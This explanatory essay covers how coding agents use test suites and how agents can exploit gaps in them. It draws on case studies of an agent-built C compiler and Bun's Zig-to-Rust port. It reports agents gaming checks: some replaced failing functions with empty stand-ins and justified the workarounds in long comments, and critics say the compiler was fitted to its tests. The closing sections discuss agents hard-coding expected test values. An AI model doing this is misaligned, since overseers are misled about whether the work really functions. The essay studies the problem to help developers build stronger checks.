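# Test suites for coding agents: how large they must be and how agents exploit their gaps

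## What tests do for a coding agent

An automated test is a short program that runs another program and compares what that program does with what it should do. A project's test suite is its collection of tests, which a developer can usually run with one command. Programmers have kept test suites for decades, mostly to check whether a change to old code has broken something.

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and reads the results in a loop until it judges a task done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. Agents can now write more code than the people in charge of them can read, so tests are often a team's only way of knowing whether its software works. It then matters a great deal how much of the required behaviour the tests check, and what agents do about the rest.

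### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model sends a final message, which may take hundreds of tool calls.

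In a hypothetical example, an online shop charges €4.90 for delivery but should deliver free from €50. A customer complains about paying for delivery on an order of exactly €50. A coding agent reads the complaint, searches the project and finds a line that waives the fee only when the goods cost more than €50. It changes the condition to "€50 or more" and runs the test suite.

Of 42 tests, 41 pass. The failing test puts €50 of goods in a basket, applies a €5 voucher and expects a fee of €4.90, but the new code returns zero. The agent opens the test file and learns from the test's name that the threshold applies to the price after vouchers. The old line also ignored vouchers, and it passed this test only because it waived the fee above €50 and not at exactly €50. The agent edits the line again to compare the discounted price, and all 42 tests pass. None of them covers an order of exactly €50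 without a voucher, so the agent adds a test for that case, runs the suite once more and reports that it has finished.

In a shorter example from Anthropic's documentation, a user asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests for a login module. The agent runs the suite, and three tests fail. It reads the code and the tests, edits the code and reruns the suite. The three tests now pass, so the agent stops.

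### Kinds of test

The voucher test could call the delivery function directly, which would make it a unit test, a check on one small part of a program in isolation. An integration test checks several parts together, for example whether the basket, the voucher database and the delivery code give the same price for an order. An end-to-end test uses the whole program as a user would, which for the shop means opening a browser, filling a basket, paying and looking for the confirmation page. Unit tests are fast, and a failure usually points close to the fault. End-to-end tests are slower and their failures are harder to trace, but they can catch a checkout button that no longer connects to anything.

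A regression test checks that existing behaviour still works, and often covers behaviour that once broke. The new test for the €50 order is a regression test, because it will fail if a later agent reintroduces the old bug. A performance test measures speed, memory use or size and fails when the result is worse than a set limit, for example if pricing a basket of 1,000 items takes more than 50 milliseconds. A set of performance tests is called a benchmark suite.

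Every test needs an oracle, which is whatever determines the right answer. In the voucher test, the oracle is a value somebody wrote down, €4.90. It could also be a rule (the fee is never negative) or another program, such as an old pricing system whose answers the new one must match.

A conformance suite belongs to a standard or an interface instead of a single program, so any implementation can run against it. For example, any JavaScript engine can run against Test262, the language's official suite. Coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that run during the tests. The shop's suite ran the faulty delivery line every time, so the line counted as covered even while it had the bug.

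### What the tests do in the loop

The most obvious use of a test is diagnosis. A failed test gives the agent the input, the expected result and the actual result in text it can use at once, whereas a customer's complaint describes a symptom. Tests also provide feedback sooner. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop*, part of a course for developers, notes that evidence that code works usually comes later, perhaps days later from a tester or weeks later from production. Until that evidence arrives, a person has to check all of the agent's output.

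Tests also help the agent decide whether to stop or keep working. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary run ends when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. Anthropic warns in its guide to best practices that without a check to run, "looks done" is the only signal available, and the user has to notice every mistake. With a test suite, the agent can keep editing until every test passes.

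Users can make this stricter. They can set a passing check as the goal of a session, which a separate evaluator then assesses after every turn. Or they can install a script that runs the tests whenever the agent tries to finish and blocks it if any fail, although Claude Code overrides the script after eight consecutive blocks and lets the turn end. A more basic weakness is that the script can catch only the bugs that the tests detect. All 42 of the shop's tests would have passed before the agent changed anything, with the customer's bug still in place.

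On longer projects, tests also protect work that the current agent knows nothing about, because a new session normally starts without the conversation from earlier ones. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* compares this to engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. In one of the article's experiments, summarised in ZenML's *LLMOps database*, agents built a copy of the claude.ai chat site over many sessions. Before starting a new feature in each session, the agent ran a basic end-to-end test by starting a chat, sending a message and checking that a reply came back. This caught bugs left by earlier sessions before agents built more features on top of them.

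The same lack of memory makes the suite useful as a record of requirements. Claude Code also loads a file of project instructions at the start of each session, plus up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of notes it saved earlier, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. But during a long session the harness compresses the conversation into a summary, which can lose detailed instructions from early on. Written instructions can also go out of date. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a project at OpenAI where one big instruction file quickly filled with stale rules, and the agents could not tell which ones still applied. An outdated test is harder to ignore because it fails. Agents can't use a rule that exists only in a chat thread or in someone's head. If the shop's voucher rule had been recorded only in a manager's email, the first edit would have looked correct.

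Agents seem to use tests as documentation. The developer Simon Willison, in *First run the tests*, reports that an agent with a question about an existing feature will very likely find and read the relevant tests. He therefore opens sessions on existing projects with a four-word prompt telling the agent to run the suite. The agent learns how to run it, gets a rough idea of the project's size from the number of tests, and becomes more likely to add tests of its own. This account is based on one experienced user's practice, not a controlled comparison.

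### Why dependence on tests grows with output

Willison estimates in *Writing code is cheap now* that most developers need a day or more to produce a few hundred lines of clean, tested code. Agents have greatly increased that output in some places. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged as of May. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and not their value. But the number of lines is close to the right measure of how much checking is needed, because someone or something still has to check the useless ones.

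Anthropic sells the tool and is not a typical employer. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses differences in when 718 firms adopted AI tools to estimate the tools' effects. In the August 2026 version, coding agents raised lines added by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but there was no significant increase in finished work. (A pull request is a proposed change that normally waits for review before it joins the main code.) *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) gives figures from a November update: 44% more lines, 35.7% more pull requests, and a borderline 13.7% rise in completed tasks. The time from submitting a change to getting approval had grown by 56.1%.

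Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) find the same narrowing later in the pipeline. In their data, a 180% rise in coding activity was accompanied by only a 30% rise in releases, a gap they attribute to human bottlenecks.

It is hard to speed up review by hiring. In the November data, 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code, and that knowledge takes time to build. The essay *Can agentic coding raise the quality bar?* concludes that verification becomes the part of the work that takes the most effort and limits how much agent work a team can safely deploy. An automated test helps because people work out the right behaviour once, and the machine can then repeat the check on every later change.

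Reviewers still seem to be reading code. In the November data, they were taking longer and commenting more, and bug reports per developer had not risen significantly. After seeing this, Woodruff withdrew an earlier claim that most teams would end up approving changes without really looking. Woodruff reasonably cautions that these firms pay for engineering analytics and are probably more disciplined than most.

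Other evidence also suggests that organisations are delegating code review to agents. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. In the survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the results may be biased. Still, organisations have a clear incentive to speed up review by delegating it. Chen and Stratton's model, as Woodruff relays it, projects that software output will rise 57.8% by 2031 if review keeps its present pace and 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding.

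Lopopolo describes an internal product that a team at OpenAI began in late August 2025 with an empty repository and a rule that no person would write any code. Codex wrote everything, including the tests. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines from roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the work at first and seven by the end, averaging 3.5 pull requests each per day.

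The total averages about 670 lines per pull request and more than 2,300 lines per engineer per day. These averages are crude because the total includes documentation and internal tools and leaves out lines that later changes deleted. Still, the daily figure is several times what Willison expects a developer to write, and it is hard to see how anyone could read that much closely while also directing the agents.

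The team did not require people to review pull requests, though they could, and agents did almost all the reviewing. Human time for trying out the product became the bottleneck, so the engineers gave Codex the means to do more of that too. For each change, the agent could start its own copy of the application, operate it through a browser, take screenshots and search the logs. With those tools it could work to requirements that were effectively performance tests, such as a service starting in under 800 milliseconds.

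The team also let few checks block a merge, and when a test failed only intermittently, the engineers often reran it later instead of holding up the work. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce so much, correcting mistakes takes little effort and waiting delays a lot of work, but he concedes that the same policy would be irresponsible at lower volume.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well this worked. The product had hundreds of internal users, and Lopopolo estimates that building it took a tenth of the time that writing it by hand would have. But the account comes from the company that sells Codex and includes no defect rate. An internal beta can also have bugs that would be unacceptable in a bank's software. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop" until they wrote their standards into the repository and had agents do the cleaning.

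### Other checks on the code

Compilers and type checkers also catch errors. A compiler, which translates source code into a form that a machine can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. A type checker catches mismatches, such as text where the program needs a number. Both cover every line they read without running the program, but they don't check whether its results, such as a delivery fee, are correct.

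*Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026) describes a small project with many such layers. Agents rebuilt an internal analytics dashboard using a type checker, a linter (a tool that flags suspect or overcomplicated code), a security scanner and rules about which modules may depend on which. Another tool looked for leaked passwords before each commit. A server then repeated the automatic checks on a clean machine, and AI reviews of security and data handling ran on a schedule. The agents broke the dependency rules a handful of times and used the error messages to correct themselves each time.

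Ordinary tests could not have caught some of the problems these layers found. An AI review of the design found three almost identical pieces of server code and explained why changing how users pick a date range had required editing more than 40 files. The dashboard could have given the right answers despite these problems, but the next change would have taken more work.

Human reviewers can judge whether a requirement makes sense, which a test of that requirement cannot do. Monitoring in production catches faults that appear only with real users and real loads, but by then they have affected users. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic estimated that if Claude had automatically reviewed every change, about a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai incidents would not have reached production. All of those bugs had got past the tests and reviewers in place at the time.

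## Two large projects that relied on their tests

Two projects at Anthropic in 2026 depended on their tests more heavily than most. In February, agents wrote a C compiler from scratch, and in May, agents translated Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language into another. In both projects, the agents produced code much faster than anyone could read it. The main accounts come from Anthropic employees using Anthropic's models, but the code is public, and outside engineers have examined and criticised it.

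### A C compiler by 16 agents

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini describes setting 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents to write a C compiler in Rust that could compile the Linux kernel. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The agents had no internet access, and the compiler uses only Rust's standard library.

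A simple loop started a new session in a fresh container (an isolated environment on the machine) whenever an old one ended. The agents chose their own tasks, with no person or other agent assigning them. They mostly took the problem that seemed most obvious to tackle next, which for much of the project was a failing test. To claim a task, an agent saved a text file named after the task in a shared folder, and the version control system rejected any other agent's attempt to claim the same task.

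Carlini writes that the tests in such a setup have to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the model will solve the wrong problem. He first looked for good test suites that compiler developers had already written. He then wrote scripts that built well-known open-source programs with the new compiler, and any failed build also counted as a test failure. As the project went on, he watched for mistakes the agents made and designed new tests to catch them.

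He also had to remember that a language model would read the results. A test run that prints thousands of lines fills up the model's context, the limited amount of text it can process at once. So the harness printed only a few lines and saved the rest in log files, with the word ERROR and the reason on the same line so that an agent could find both with a text search. It also computed summary statistics in advance so that the agents did not have to recompute them.

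Claude also can't tell how much time has passed and would spend hours running tests. Carlini added a fast mode that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so a test that passed before an edit and failed afterwards meant the edit had broken something. Different agents got different samples, to spread the checking over the whole suite. If the samples were independent, 16 agents running 10% each would together cover about 81% of the tests, and with 1% each only about 15%.

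Near the end of the project, the agents frequently broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini responded with a continuous integration pipeline, which runs tests automatically on each submitted change, and with stricter rules to block changes that broke working code. This helped, but the agents still had to find changes that would pass these checks. When Carlini tried to fix the compiler's remaining limitations, new features and bug fixes still often broke things that had worked before.

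### Using GCC to divide up the kernel

Once the pass rate reached 99%, each agent took a different small open-source program, such as the database SQLite, and worked on getting it to compile. The Linux kernel was much harder to divide among the agents because it is one huge program, and a single compiler bug can stop all of it from working. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

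Carlini solved this with GCC, an established open-source C compiler. A new harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, Claude's compiler had handled its files correctly. If it failed, the fault was somewhere in those files, and the agent could switch some of them to GCC and try again.

Suppose that Claude's compiler compiled 40 files and got one of them wrong. An agent could find the bad file in at most six builds by switching half of the remaining suspect files to GCC each time. Each agent had a different random selection of files, so the agents tended to find different bugs and could work in parallel again. Some bugs appeared only when Claude's compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, and the agents needed a further search to find those pairs.

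GCC was the oracle, because Carlini could assume that it compiled any file correctly. The technique is related to differential testing, in which developers compare a program with another that does the same job.

### What the compiler could and couldn't do

The finished compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families. It could also build large programs such as the database PostgreSQL and the video tool FFmpeg, as well as the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler suites, including GCC's "torture tests".

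However, even with all its optimisations turned on, the compiler produced less efficient programs than GCC does with all optimisations turned off. Carlini had assigned one agent to make the output more efficient, but he doesn't mention any performance tests. A suite that checks only whether compiled programs give the right results won't detect that they are slow.

The compiler also relied on GCC for one part of the kernel. On x86 machines, Linux starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage has to fit into 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for this stage, which Carlini describes as cheating. A test that checks only whether the kernel starts would pass whichever compiler built this stage. The agents had also begun an assembler and a linker, which turn a compiler's output into a runnable program, but these still had bugs, and the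 demonstration used GCC's versions.

Carlini had tried the same project with earlier models. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but it could not build any large real project. This is probably the clearest evidence in his account that a good score on standard suites is not enough. The Opus 4.6 version did far better on real programs but still failed to build some, and Carlini says it can't yet replace an ordinary compiler.

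Chris Lattner, an outside expert who built Clang, one of GCC's main rivals, came to a similar view from reading the code. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he considered the project a milestone and called the compiler a competent textbook implementation, like the early work of a strong undergraduate team. But several design choices suggested to him that the agents had worked towards passing the tests, where a human engineer would have built something more general. He expected the compiler to do poorly on code unlike its test suite, and he thought its public bug tracker confirmed this. This is an expert's judgement, since Lattner did not measure how often the compiler failed, but it fits the weaknesses that Carlini lists.

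Lattner also thinks the model's training helped the agents a good deal. In his view, the training data clearly included GCC and LLVM (the compiler framework that Clang uses), and Claude effectively translated large parts of them into Rust. He doesn't object, since he learned from GCC himself when he was building Clang. But it means the agents had more than the tests to guide them, even without an internet connection. Lattner saw nothing new in the design, and a team of agents might do worse on a kind of program with fewer well-known examples.

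Carlini was uneasy about the result. He used to look for security holes in companies' products, and he worries about programmers releasing software they have never checked personally. He writes that when agents work alone, it is easy to see the tests pass and assume the job is done, which is rarely true.

### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun, like the older Node.js, runs JavaScript outside a web browser. It also installs packages, bundles code and runs tests. It has more than 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code runs on it. Anthropic bought the company behind Bun in December 2025. At the time, most of Bun's code was in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. If they forget to release memory, the program gradually uses more of it. If they release it too early or twice, the program may crash or become open to attack.

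In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, lists over a dozen bugs from a single release, nearly all of this kind. His team already ran its tests with a memory-error detector on every commit, but bugs kept getting through. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes and inserts much of the clean-up code automatically, so moving to Rust would prevent whole classes of bugs that the team would otherwise have to fix one at a time.

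Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would need about a year to rewrite it, and the team would not be able to fix bugs or add features in the meantime. He decided to spend a week testing whether a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 could do it. The plan was to port the Zig to Rust mechanically, file by file, changing as little behaviour as possible. The team could make the code look more like ordinary Rust later.

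The existing tests made this plan practical. They were written in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with added types, and did not depend on the language of Bun's own code, so they could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. Willison points out that the suite could therefore act as a conformance suite for the port.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express each common Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of memory in the data structures had to last. After a trial on three files, Sumner started on all 1,448. At peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once and wrote around 1,300 lines a minute.

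For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others reviewed it and a fourth applied their corrections. During translation, the reviewers compared the Rust with the original Zig. They worked in separate contexts without the first agent's reasoning and were told to look for reasons the code was wrong.

One of the bugs they found involved a C library that closes connections between programs. The library takes a moment to finish closing a connection and needs the connection's memory until then. The new Rust code released that memory immediately, so the library would have kept using it after its release and then released it a second time. The move to Rust was meant to prevent this type of bug, but the code compiled without errors because part of the work happened outside Rust.

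None of the translated code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents used as a to-do list. When Sumner asked them to get everything to compile, some replaced the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the agents stopped doing this within a few hours.

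Once Bun could run, the agents started on the failing tests. Two days after the first full run on the build servers, the number of test files with failures had dropped from 972 to 23. The last failures took longer, partly because Windows needed more work. On 14 May, 11 days after the start, the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun tests. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and he checked himself that the tests were running. He then merged the port, although he was not yet confident enough to release it.

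On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests in 4,174 files and made 1,386,826 individual checks. It made 1,259,953 checks on macOS and 1,007,544 on Windows. These totals probably count every time a check runs, so a single check inside a loop may count many times. The suite was still very large, and people had been adding to it for years.

The model usage before the merge would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. The port added just over a million lines, so that is about 16 cents a line, compared with 20 cents for the C compiler. Neither figure includes the engineers' time or the cost of writing the tests that both projects started with.

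### Bugs that got past every check

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions from the port, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. One involved an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true while the program runs. In Zig, Bun's assertions always ran the code inside them, but the Rust version used a kind of assertion that release builds skip, including the code inside. One of these assertions contained code that registered a file for live reloading, so live reloading worked in debug builds but broke for some users of the released program.

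In another case, Bun's Zig code ignored a leftover byte when reading certain text files, but the Rust function that replaced it crashed.

An agent had also left a temporary value in the part of Bun that stores long file names. This reduced the maximum number of names from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects reached but the tests evidently did not. The lower limit also exposed a bug that the agents had copied from the Zig code, in which the program went one place past the end of a list. On macOS and Linux, the Zig version would have written to the wrong memory without warning. The Rust version crashed, which is safer but still a failure for the user.

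### Kelley's objection

The day after Sumner's post, Andrew Kelley objected in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that Bun's Zig code had passed the same suite and was still full of bugs. He asked how passing that suite could now be enough to trust a million lines of new code that nobody had reviewed. Kelley is not a neutral critic, because he created Zig and relations between his project and Bun had broken down by then, but his argument is a good one.

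Kelley's objection makes Sumner's claim sound stronger than it was. Sumner never said the suite would catch everything, and he also credited the reviewing agents and his habit of correcting the process whenever it produced bad code. There are three replies to Kelley, each answering part of the objection.

The first is that a port is easier to check than new software. The Rust version only had to behave like the Zig version, bugs included, so the suite had to detect differences between the two but didn't have to find every old bug. The agents could also look at the Zig code when the tests didn't settle a question. However, old bugs had survived in places the tests didn't reach, and translation mistakes could survive in the same places. The limit on file names was one of them.

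Rust's compiler also provided a check that the old code had never been through. Many memory bugs appear only when events happen in an unusual order, so a test can run the faulty line thousands of times without failing. The compiler can reject such code without running it. This explains how a test suite that was too weak for the Zig code could be more adequate for the Rust code. The compiler doesn't catch a wrong limit or a missing action, however, because code with either mistake is still valid Rust.

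The compiler also can't guarantee memory safety in code that programmers have marked as "unsafe". In July, this was about 4% of Bun's Rust code, much of it single lines that dealt with C or C++. Tero Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (2026), argued that the port contained so much unsafe code that it had probably failed to deliver the memory safety it promised. Sumner's measurements suggest that the port did at least reduce memory leaks. When he built the same project 2,000 times in one process, the last Zig version used 6,745 megabytes of memory and the Rust version used 609. The team had also improved its tools for finding leaks, so not all of the reduction came from the change of language.

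Finally, calling the code unreviewed is fair only if reviews by AI don't count. Two agents reviewed all of the translated code before it went in. Sumner also read a lot of it next to the Zig, partly to check that the agents were catching real discrepancies. It is hard to know how effective the agents' reviews were, because Sumner gives examples of bugs they found but doesn't estimate how many they missed. They did miss all 19 regressions. The reviewers were also copies of the model that wrote the code, so they may have tended to overlook the same things it did.

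Kelley said Bun had bugs because the team hadn't spent enough time finding and fixing them. After the merge, the team spent much more time doing so. *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), a changelog for the week of the merge, lists fixes for 36 security problems that attackers could have reached, some of which may have dated from the Zig version. By July, the team had also completed 11 rounds of AI security review.

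The team had also begun constantly fuzzing Bun's parsers, running them on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see what breaks. About 100 billion runs had led to around 15 proposed fixes. Sumner says the team was already fuzzing other parts of Bun before the port, while Kelley says the team had told him it was not fuzzing anything. Either way, the Rust version went through checks that the Zig version had not, so the port should not get all the credit for the improvements.

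### The record since the release

The Rust version was in wide use before its official release. Claude Code switched to it on 17 June, and Sumner wrote that startup got slightly faster on Linux but otherwise hardly anyone noticed. Willison confirmed the switch by searching his own copy of Claude Code, where he found the names of 563 Rust source files. The smooth switch is good evidence that the port could handle one large application, although other programs use parts of Bun that Claude Code does not.

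The stable release, Bun 1.4, came out on 20 August, after Sumner had missed several announced dates. Piirainen complained about the delays and about how automated the project had become. Over the previous month, Bun's main bot had made about 15,800 commits, and the project had more than 5,000 open pull requests. This suggests that people were reading only a small part of the code being added, though it doesn't show that the code was bad.

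*Bun 1.4* (Sumner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team had fixed more than 2,900 issues since version 1.3 and added 1,517 tests from Node.js's suite. The team also kept a Claude Code session running to find bugs by comparing the new version's output with that of Node.js and the last Zig version. So it did not treat its original suite as sufficient, even after every test had passed.

More regressions appeared after the release. *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026), the release notes for the 4 September update, lists fixes for 202 issues and labels at least eight as regressions in 1.4.0. Some web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less stopped too early. Others could lose the end of a response if the server closed the connection during an upload. Bun could also leave out code that a program needed.

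It is unclear from the notes how many of these bugs came from the port. Version 1.4 also contained many new features, and at least one of the eight bugs probably had another cause. That bug affected how JavaScript turns an array into text. The JavaScript engine handles this, and it is written in C++ and was not part of the port. If the port caused all eight, the number of known regressions would rise from 19 to at least 27.

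Some users have had few problems with the new version. Eric Allam (2026) describes in *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* how Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for other developers, moved to Bun 1.4.4 in October. Its Bun containers had previously used Node.js to run the company's own code, but now use Bun for everything.

An upgrade described on a Japanese developer blog, エンジニアノート, went slightly less smoothly. *Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026) lists four things that stopped working in the November upgrade, including code that read data from a stream. The old version returned all the waiting data at once, but the new one returned a single piece, so the program received only part of it. The blog describes all four problems as easy to fix. It says the projects had few tests of their own, so most of the checking consisted of starting the programs and sending them requests.

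The port has gone better than Kelley's objection might suggest. Kelley admits that he didn't think the technology was ready, and that Sumner managed it anyway. But he was right that passing the suite was not enough, since users and later checks found bugs in code that had passed every test. Nobody seems to have published an independent comparison of how many bugs the two versions had, and making one now would be difficult because one version has been checked much more than the other.

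The Bun team has since made a similar point about its port of Microsoft's TypeScript type checker, which it announced in October in *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026). The port passes all 51,210 tests in the official conformance suite, but the team writes that for such a complex program, "conformance tests aren't enough". The team therefore deliberately misconfigured 72 popular open-source projects and compared the port's error messages with those of the official checker. Every error had to have the same code and appear at the same place in the same file.

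### Checks that people had already built

Both projects began with most of their checks already in place. Carlini borrowed test suites from compiler developers and used existing software as further tests. GCC could compile any part of the kernel that Claude's compiler got wrong. Bun had its own large test suite and a working program in Zig, and its developers could also compare it with Node.js. The people in charge still had plenty to do, but they didn't have to define from scratch what a C compiler or a JavaScript runtime should do.

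Gergely Orosz's newsletter article *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* (2026) lists an extremely robust test suite as one of the conditions for repeating the port elsewhere. He says a team would also need a motivated engineer who knows the code very well and a willingness to spend a lot on the model without knowing how well it will work. He quotes the developer Mitchell Hashimoto, who considers Fable especially good at difficult, focused tasks where success is easy to measure. Lattner says much the same about coding agents in general.

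Paul Dix, another developer, thinks people who dismiss the port because it had an oracle are underrating it. In a passage Willison quotes, Dix argues that if people can build a way to verify the software and direct the AI properly, the AI can keep improving a very complex program until it works. He may be right, but these two projects are weak evidence for his claim because so much of the verification existed beforehand. The product that Lopopolo's team built at OpenAI is closer to the usual situation, because its tests had to be written along with the code. Likewise, unless the online shop with the voucher rule has an older system that already charges the right delivery fee, someone has to decide the fee and write a test for it.

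## Why code can pass every test and still be wrong

The online shop's tests all passed while the shop was overcharging a customer, because none of them placed an order of exactly €50 without a voucher. Wrong code can also pass when a test runs the right case but checks too little of the result, for example by confirming that the checkout page loads without checking the total. The test's expected answer can also be wrong. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) examined programming tasks and tests taken from real projects, and found that some tests required the code to reproduce a typing error and others checked something unrelated to the task.

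Some faults don't show up in a program's output. Leo de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, gives the example of an encryption library that returns correct results but takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others. An attacker who times it could learn something about the key, but tests that compare only outputs would all pass.

### Too many cases to test

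More tests help, but the number of possible cases grows much faster than the number of tests anyone can write. Suppose the shop's checkout has 20 options that can each be on or off, such as gift wrapping, express delivery and a member's discount. Testing each option on and off takes 40 tests. But express delivery and a voucher might each work alone and give the wrong fee together. There are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs of options, each with four possible settings, which makes 760 combinations. The full set of 20 options has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 configurations. At one second each, testing them all would take about 12 days, and someone would still have to know the right price for every one.

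Eight well-chosen configurations are enough to cover all 760 pair settings, because each order sets all 20 options at once and so covers one setting of every pair. But some bugs appear only when three or more options are set in a particular way. The options are also only part of the input. The bug in the delivery fee depended on an amount of money, so no combination of on/off settings would have revealed it.

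A test suite barely constrains what a program does in the cases it doesn't test. Suppose the checkout only has to decide whether delivery is free in each of the 1,048,576 configurations, and 40 tests check the answer for 40 of them. Each of the other 1,048,536 answers could be yes or no, which gives 2^1,048,536 possible behaviours, a number with more than 315,000 digits. All of them would pass every test, but only one is right in every configuration.

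In practice, programmers and agents usually write short, general rules rather than choosing among these behaviours at random. A general rule that gets 40 varied cases right will probably get many others right too. How much you can infer from a passing suite therefore depends on how the program came to pass it.

### The claim that agents exploit every gap

Several experienced developers think that agents do badly wherever the tests allow it. Carlini's warning that an imperfect verifier makes Claude solve the wrong problem is a moderate version of this view. Dan Luu (2026) goes further in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, writing that when agents ship hundreds or thousands of changes a day, "everything that's not constrained from degrading will rapidly degrade".

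In *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (2026), compiler researcher John Regehr uses "degree of freedom" to mean any important aspect of a program that no automatic check controls, and he wants coding agents to have none. He points out that Claude's C compiler passed GCC's torture tests and still had 34 easily found bugs that made it translate programs incorrectly. He also had Codex write routines for analysing code inside a compiler, with tools that checked whether the routines were correct and precise. The routines were better than any he had seen in a real compiler, but he had set no limit on length, and some were quite large.

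De Moura's version is the strongest: "for any fixed testing strategy, a sufficiently adversarial system can overfit to it". This is true as a statement about what is possible, but it isn't evidence of how adversarial today's agents are. De Moura's claim that Claude's compiler hard-codes values to satisfy its tests and will not generalise seems too harsh. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) ran the compiler on valid programs that combined several features of C, and it handled more than 97% of them correctly. Its main weakness was that it accepted invalid programs, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The torture tests contain only valid programs, so the agents had no test that checked whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

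A proof about a program covers only the property that somebody chose to state. De Moura, who created Lean, a system for writing programs and machine-checked proofs about them, argues that a proof "cannot be gamed" because it covers every input. In his main example, Claude wrote a Lean version of the zlib compression library and proved that, for files under a gigabyte, decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. But a compressor that never made any file smaller could satisfy the same theorem.

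The claim that agents exploit gaps can mean that they damage untested behaviour by accident, fit their code to the tests they can see, or knowingly cheat. There is evidence that agents do all three, but not that they find and exploit every gap. Bun's tests had plenty of gaps, yet by July the team knew of only 19 regressions from the port. The agents had the old code to copy, but there would have been far more regressions if they had exploited every gap.

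### Accidental damage

The rapid degradation Luu describes can happen even when an agent isn't looking for gaps. Any change to a program has a small chance of breaking something elsewhere. When a test covers the broken behaviour, the agent finds out within minutes and repairs it. Other damage stays, so it builds up mainly in untested parts of the program.

For example, suppose each change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a particular untested feature. The chance that the feature still works after 1,000 changes is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. A team that merges 10 changes a day takes more than three months to make 1,000 changes, while a team that merges 500 a day takes two days, leaving users much less time to notice the fault and report it. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and Luu is describing experience with agents rather than a measured rate. But the calculation shows how agents could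 make software worse much faster than people do, even if each change is as careful as a person's.

Speed and readability can also decline gradually without any test starting to fail. Luu notes that for almost all real problems, a program can meet a strict test of correctness and still be better or worse in other respects. Claude's compiler, for example, produced slow programs. Regehr guesses that the agents would have done much better if their tests had also counted the instructions each compiled program executed. He calls this pure speculation, but if he is right, the agents were able to write a better compiler and had no feedback showing where it was slow.

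### Selection for passing

An agent that keeps editing until the tests pass is using the tests to choose between versions of the program. This eliminates many wrong versions, but the agent can still end up with a wrong one that passes.

Suppose that out of every 100 attempts at a task, an agent writes 20 correct programs, 10 wrong ones that pass the tests and 70 wrong ones that fail. The tests help a lot here, because only 20% of all the programs are correct, but two thirds of the 30 that pass are. Now suppose that on a harder task the agent writes only 2 correct programs but still 10 wrong ones that pass. Then 10 of the 12 programs that pass, or 83%, are wrong.

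Repeated attempts make this worse. On the harder task, a single attempt has an 88% chance of failing the tests, and the user then knows that the code doesn't work. If the agent keeps trying with the same odds, it will eventually pass, but the passing version has an 83% chance of being wrong, which would be worse for the user than a failed test.

Real agents' attempts aren't independent, because agents read the error messages and learn from them. This can help a lot, as when the agent in the shop example discovered the voucher rule from a failed test. But the message also contains the exact value the test expects, which is all an agent needs to write a special case for that test.

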